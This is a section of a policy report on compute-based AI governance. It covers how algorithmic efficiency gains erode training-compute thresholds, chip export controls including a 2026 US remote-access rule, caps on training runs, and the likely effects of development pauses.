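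*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that both the EU threshold and the revoked American one ignore the compute used to run a finished model. It lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing one, or let a model use more compute when it answers. The last method requires no extra training compute.

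These thresholds don't limit compute, so they should have little direct effect on algorithmic progress under either reading. But algorithmic progress has a large effect on the thresholds.

### How fast a threshold erodes

If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, the compute needed to match a model that once took 10^25 FLOP falls to 10^25 / r^t after t years. The table shows the result after three years. The costs are based on $2 per chip-hour and the average chip speed that Meta and DeepSeek achieved, about 340 trillion operations per second.

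| Efficiency growth per year | Compute needed after three years | Cost of the run | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | $16 million | 58 years |
| 1.5x | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.8 million | 17 years |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | $600,000 | 2.2 years |
| 10x | 10^22 FLOP | $16,000 | 3 weeks |

At the highest rate, a regulator tracking the same capability would have to monitor almost anyone who could rent two servers. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

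The fastest published estimates probably can't be extended over three years. At the top rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the compute needed would fall to 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, about as much as all the experiments in the original Transformer paper used.

The right rate of algorithmic progress to assume also depends on the policy. Estimates of catch-up progress include gains from distillation. Under a reporting threshold, leading developers keep training stronger models to distill from, so a fast rate may be appropriate. A cap that stopped them would eventually slow these gains.

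The largest training runs have also grown, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models. Hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, according to estimates cited on artificialintelligenceact.eu, although only a handful did when the EU passed the Act. Regulators therefore have reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. To cover only the most advanced models, they would have to raise it to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years if the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year. To cover every model as capable as those that once took 10^25 FLOP, they would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP over the same period if training efficiency triples each year.

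The EU's stated aim implies raising the compute threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise describes 10^26 as a number meant to rise over time. Raising the threshold makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before, but less sense if it comes from a specific ability, such as helping to build a biological weapon, because a model with that ability remains dangerous after better ones appear.

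### Small and large developers

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability as its cost falls. The performance effect lets developers with the most compute reach new capabilities. The largest developers will therefore probably discover dangerous abilities first. Governments can prepare before other developers catch up.

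Improvements that help more at larger scales strengthen the performance effect relative to the access effect. For example, suppose the gain from new methods grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.39, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Methods that give a 27-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP would then give a smaller gain with less compute.

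| Developer's training compute | Efficiency gain | Compute the old methods would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 27x | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 11x | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.8x | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

To match a model that once took 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, two and a half times what a constant 27-fold gain would imply. The threshold would therefore erode more slowly than progress at the frontier suggests. A developer limited to 10^22 FLOP would gain very little from the same methods.

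This difference should make controls on large developers more effective, but distillation weakens this effect. A small developer that trains on a frontier model's outputs benefits indirectly from methods that only work well at a scale it cannot afford.

### Critics and defenders of thresholds

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, and concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance* gives the examples of extra compute used when a model answers, distillation, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training.

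Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what developers must do about them. Compute tends to rise with capability, and regulators can measure it cheaply. A developer also knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists.

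Hooker's criticism is strong against a fixed compute threshold that alone determines which models are safe. It is weaker against the EU's version, because the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for reasons that include algorithmic improvements, and lets it designate models below the threshold based on criteria such as how many people use them. But the threshold works as a filter only if officials revise it often enough. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a threshold left unrevised for one year would be ten times too high to track a specific capability.

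### Chip export controls

Export controls limit compute in the countries they target, including compute for experiments. Until recently, however, American controls let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. The law firm WilmerHale recalls in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that American officials had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity.

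In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this gap. BIS (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms, which took effect on 19 November:

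- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries.
- "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip speed, at one data centre or several linked ones.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, except for qualifying sales to companies with American headquarters.
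- The rule abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

It is still unclear how strict the rule will be. BIS will decide on licences for data centres case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and is accepting public comments until January 2027. Congress is also considering several bills on chip exports.

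The threshold of 12 million units equals about 750 H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). A cluster that size is small by frontier standards but useful for research. It could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, or all the experiments in the Transformer paper in under three minutes. Suppliers would not need a licence under this part of the rule for a data centre below the threshold.

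On the input-driven reading, developers in a country that loses access to chips discover fewer algorithmic improvements and also train smaller models. They can make up for part of the loss by borrowing methods and distilling foreign models. The worldwide effect could be small. If chip factories are already selling everything they make, the chips that China can't buy go to other customers, and the experiments move to other countries.

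On the expectation-driven reading, the targeted developers' algorithms keep improving, so demand for AI determines what happens next. Suppose a country has a fixed number of chips and efficiency triples. Its chips can then supply three times as much AI, but the price has to fall before customers will use it all. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, revenue per chip changes by a factor of:

3^(1 − 1/ε)

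With an elasticity of 2, each chip earns 73 per cent more, so smuggling or renting chips becomes more profitable. With an elasticity of 0.5, each chip earns a third as much as before, and developers can manage with fewer chips. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity of 1.11, which implies that each chip earns only 12 per cent more. If the long-run elasticity is higher, algorithmic progress will gradually make export controls harder to enforce.

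Sanderson and colleagues cite a statement by DeepSeek's chief executive that the company's problem was chip bans, not a lack of money. This suggests that the bans restricted the company's compute, but not that they slowed its discovery of better methods.

### Caps on training runs

Several researchers have proposed that governments forbid training runs above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them, with first authors Al Ramiah, Scher, Miotti and Aguirre, give numerical thresholds. The table shows the levels above which each would ban an activity or require a licence or monitoring.

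| Proposal | Training run banned above | Training run regulated above | Hardware banned above | Hardware regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

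The highest of these caps is 1,000 times the lowest. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's training compute is half of the highest cap and 500 times the lowest. DeepSeek-V3 would also have exceeded the lowest cap, which Scher and colleagues combine with a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training.

A limit on hardware speed can be stricter than the limit on training compute that accompanies it. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, roughly 10,000 H100s, would take more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit also restricts experiments on that cluster, but it doesn't restrict a company's total compute unless governments also limit how many clusters the company can use.

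Experiments probably use much more compute than final training runs. If final runs still take a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, and a cap on single runs halved that amount, the company could use the freed compute to increase its other research compute by about 6 per cent. On the input-driven reading, the cap could therefore slightly speed up the discovery of better methods.

The next table compares a freeze on the largest training run with a freeze on all compute. As in the earlier worked example, the return to research is 1, and without a freeze, training compute would quadruple each year while experimental compute, staff and efficiency would triple. The figures show effective compute after three years as a multiple of its starting level.

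| Policy | Experimental compute alone drives efficiency | Staff and experimental compute count equally | Efficiency grows with time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,728 | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| Largest training run frozen | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| All compute frozen | 4.3 | 9.4 | 27 |

Freezing the size of the largest training run has a large effect whatever drives algorithmic progress, because training compute stops growing. The cause of algorithmic progress matters only if the freeze also covers experiments. In that case, effective compute after three years could be about 4 to 27 times its starting level.

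The middle row assumes that scale-dependent improvements contribute nothing. If half of past efficiency growth, measured in logarithms, came from existing methods working better in larger runs, freezing the size of the largest run would end that half. Effective compute would then reach only 5.2 times its starting level. This would affect large developers most, since small ones well below the cap could keep growing and get the gains that larger developers already have.

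### Would research turn to smaller models?

A common objection to all these limits is that they would encourage research that makes them obsolete. Under directed technical change, developers would shift towards methods that work well in small models, which are the hardest to control because anyone with a few chips can use them.

The usual reply is that researchers still need compute to find out which ideas work. Barnett notes in the study behind his catalogue of innovations that restricting compute may therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as training.

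This reply works better for limits on total compute than for caps on single runs. Researchers could divide a project of 10^24 FLOP, the typical size in 2028 if Barnett's trend continues, into 100 runs of 10^22 FLOP each. None of the runs would exceed even the strictest proposal's threshold for regulating training. They might have trouble testing methods whose advantages appear only in very large runs, but they could still test many others.

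Sanderson and colleagues want governments to monitor algorithmic research, and possibly guide it, because hardware limits can't prevent every gain from better algorithms. *The Closing Window* goes further, with a plan to restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to spread one training run over many small clusters. It argues that governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

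That conclusion is reasonable for its own plan even if compute drives efficiency. The plan caps training runs and monitors large clusters, but it permits small training runs and lets companies keep running existing models, so researchers would still have plenty of compute for small experiments. A freeze on everyone's total compute would reduce the need for restrictions on research only if the input-driven reading were correct.

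Enforcing limits on research would be difficult. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which is more practical while few people can advance the frontier. It acknowledges that researchers could move to uncooperative countries and that such measures would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Those systems could find better algorithms without another large training run, so governments would also have to monitor how people use finished models.

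Governments also cannot easily take back a method once people know it. *The Closing Window* classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A compute limit introduced after an important discovery can slow the next discovery, but it has to account for the compute that the earlier one already saves.

### Slowing or pausing development

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that governments could use to stop dangerous AI development. Training compute would be the trigger, and test results would help adjust the threshold over time. The paper cites the EU's power to revise its threshold quickly as a useful precedent, but notes that experts would still have to work out what the new number should be.

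Some company leaders now support a slower pace too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive called for third-party evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety.

The lasting effect of a temporary pause depends on the direction of causation. Suppose an outside authority freezes compute for two years. In the ideas world from the start of the report, efficiency still quadruples during the freeze. Compute there follows the square of efficiency, so when the freeze ends, investors immediately want 16 times as much compute, which puts development back on its old path. In the budget world, efficiency stops improving during the freeze. If the fund then resumes its yearly increases from the frozen level, development stays two years behind its old path.

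A real pause would probably have an effect between these two. Investors who wanted to catch up immediately might have to wait for chips, especially if manufacturers had built fewer factories during the pause. But if manufacturers had kept producing chips and customers had stored them, development could speed up sharply afterwards. A plan for a pause therefore needs to cover chip production and how quickly training resumes.

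Companies also tried short pauses of their own in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September that it would pause training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. Nobody seems to have measured how these pauses affected algorithmic progress, and any effect would be very hard to detect. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, two weeks of progress is a gain of about 4 per cent, far smaller than the uncertainty in any published estimate. Competitors can also keep finding and publishing new methods while one company pauses.

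### When both readings hold

The table gives the likely effect of each policy on algorithmic progress if compute produces efficiency, if efficiency attracts compute, and if both are true.

| Policy | Input-driven reading | Expectation-driven reading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Little direct effect; the threshold erodes as inputs grow | Little direct effect; the threshold erodes whatever happens to inputs | Erosion could speed up as efficiency gains pay for more experiments |
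| Export controls | Fewer discoveries in the targeted country, partly offset by borrowed methods | Efficiency continues; evasion pays better if demand for AI is elastic | Fewer local discoveries, but each one can make restricted chips more valuable |
| Cap on single training runs | Experiments continue; scale-dependent gains stop growing | Efficiency continues; money may move to experiments and to running models | Money moved to experiments could speed up discovery |
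| Freeze on all compute | Efficiency growth slows over several years | Efficiency continues for a time; less funding could later reduce research staff | Efficiency slows, and development partly catches up after the freeze |

When both readings hold, a policy that makes compute more expensive can have a larger effect than the direct loss of chips alone. Suppose a 1 per cent fall in compute lowers algorithmic efficiency by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent fall in efficiency lowers the compute that investors will pay for by 1 per cent. If higher costs initially cut compute by 10 per cent, efficiency falls by 5 per cent, so investors cut compute by another 5 per cent, and so on. Compute eventually falls by 20 per cent and efficiency by 10 per cent, compared with what they would have been without the policy.

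A strictly enforced limit on the quantity of compute doesn't set off this chain. Investors can't buy more than the limit allows, and lower expectations reduce purchases only if demand falls below the limit. Their expectations instead affect the price of chips, and therefore the reward for breaking the rules. If algorithms keep improving under a freeze and demand for AI is elastic, that reward grows every year, so governments would have to spend more on enforcement to maintain the same limit.
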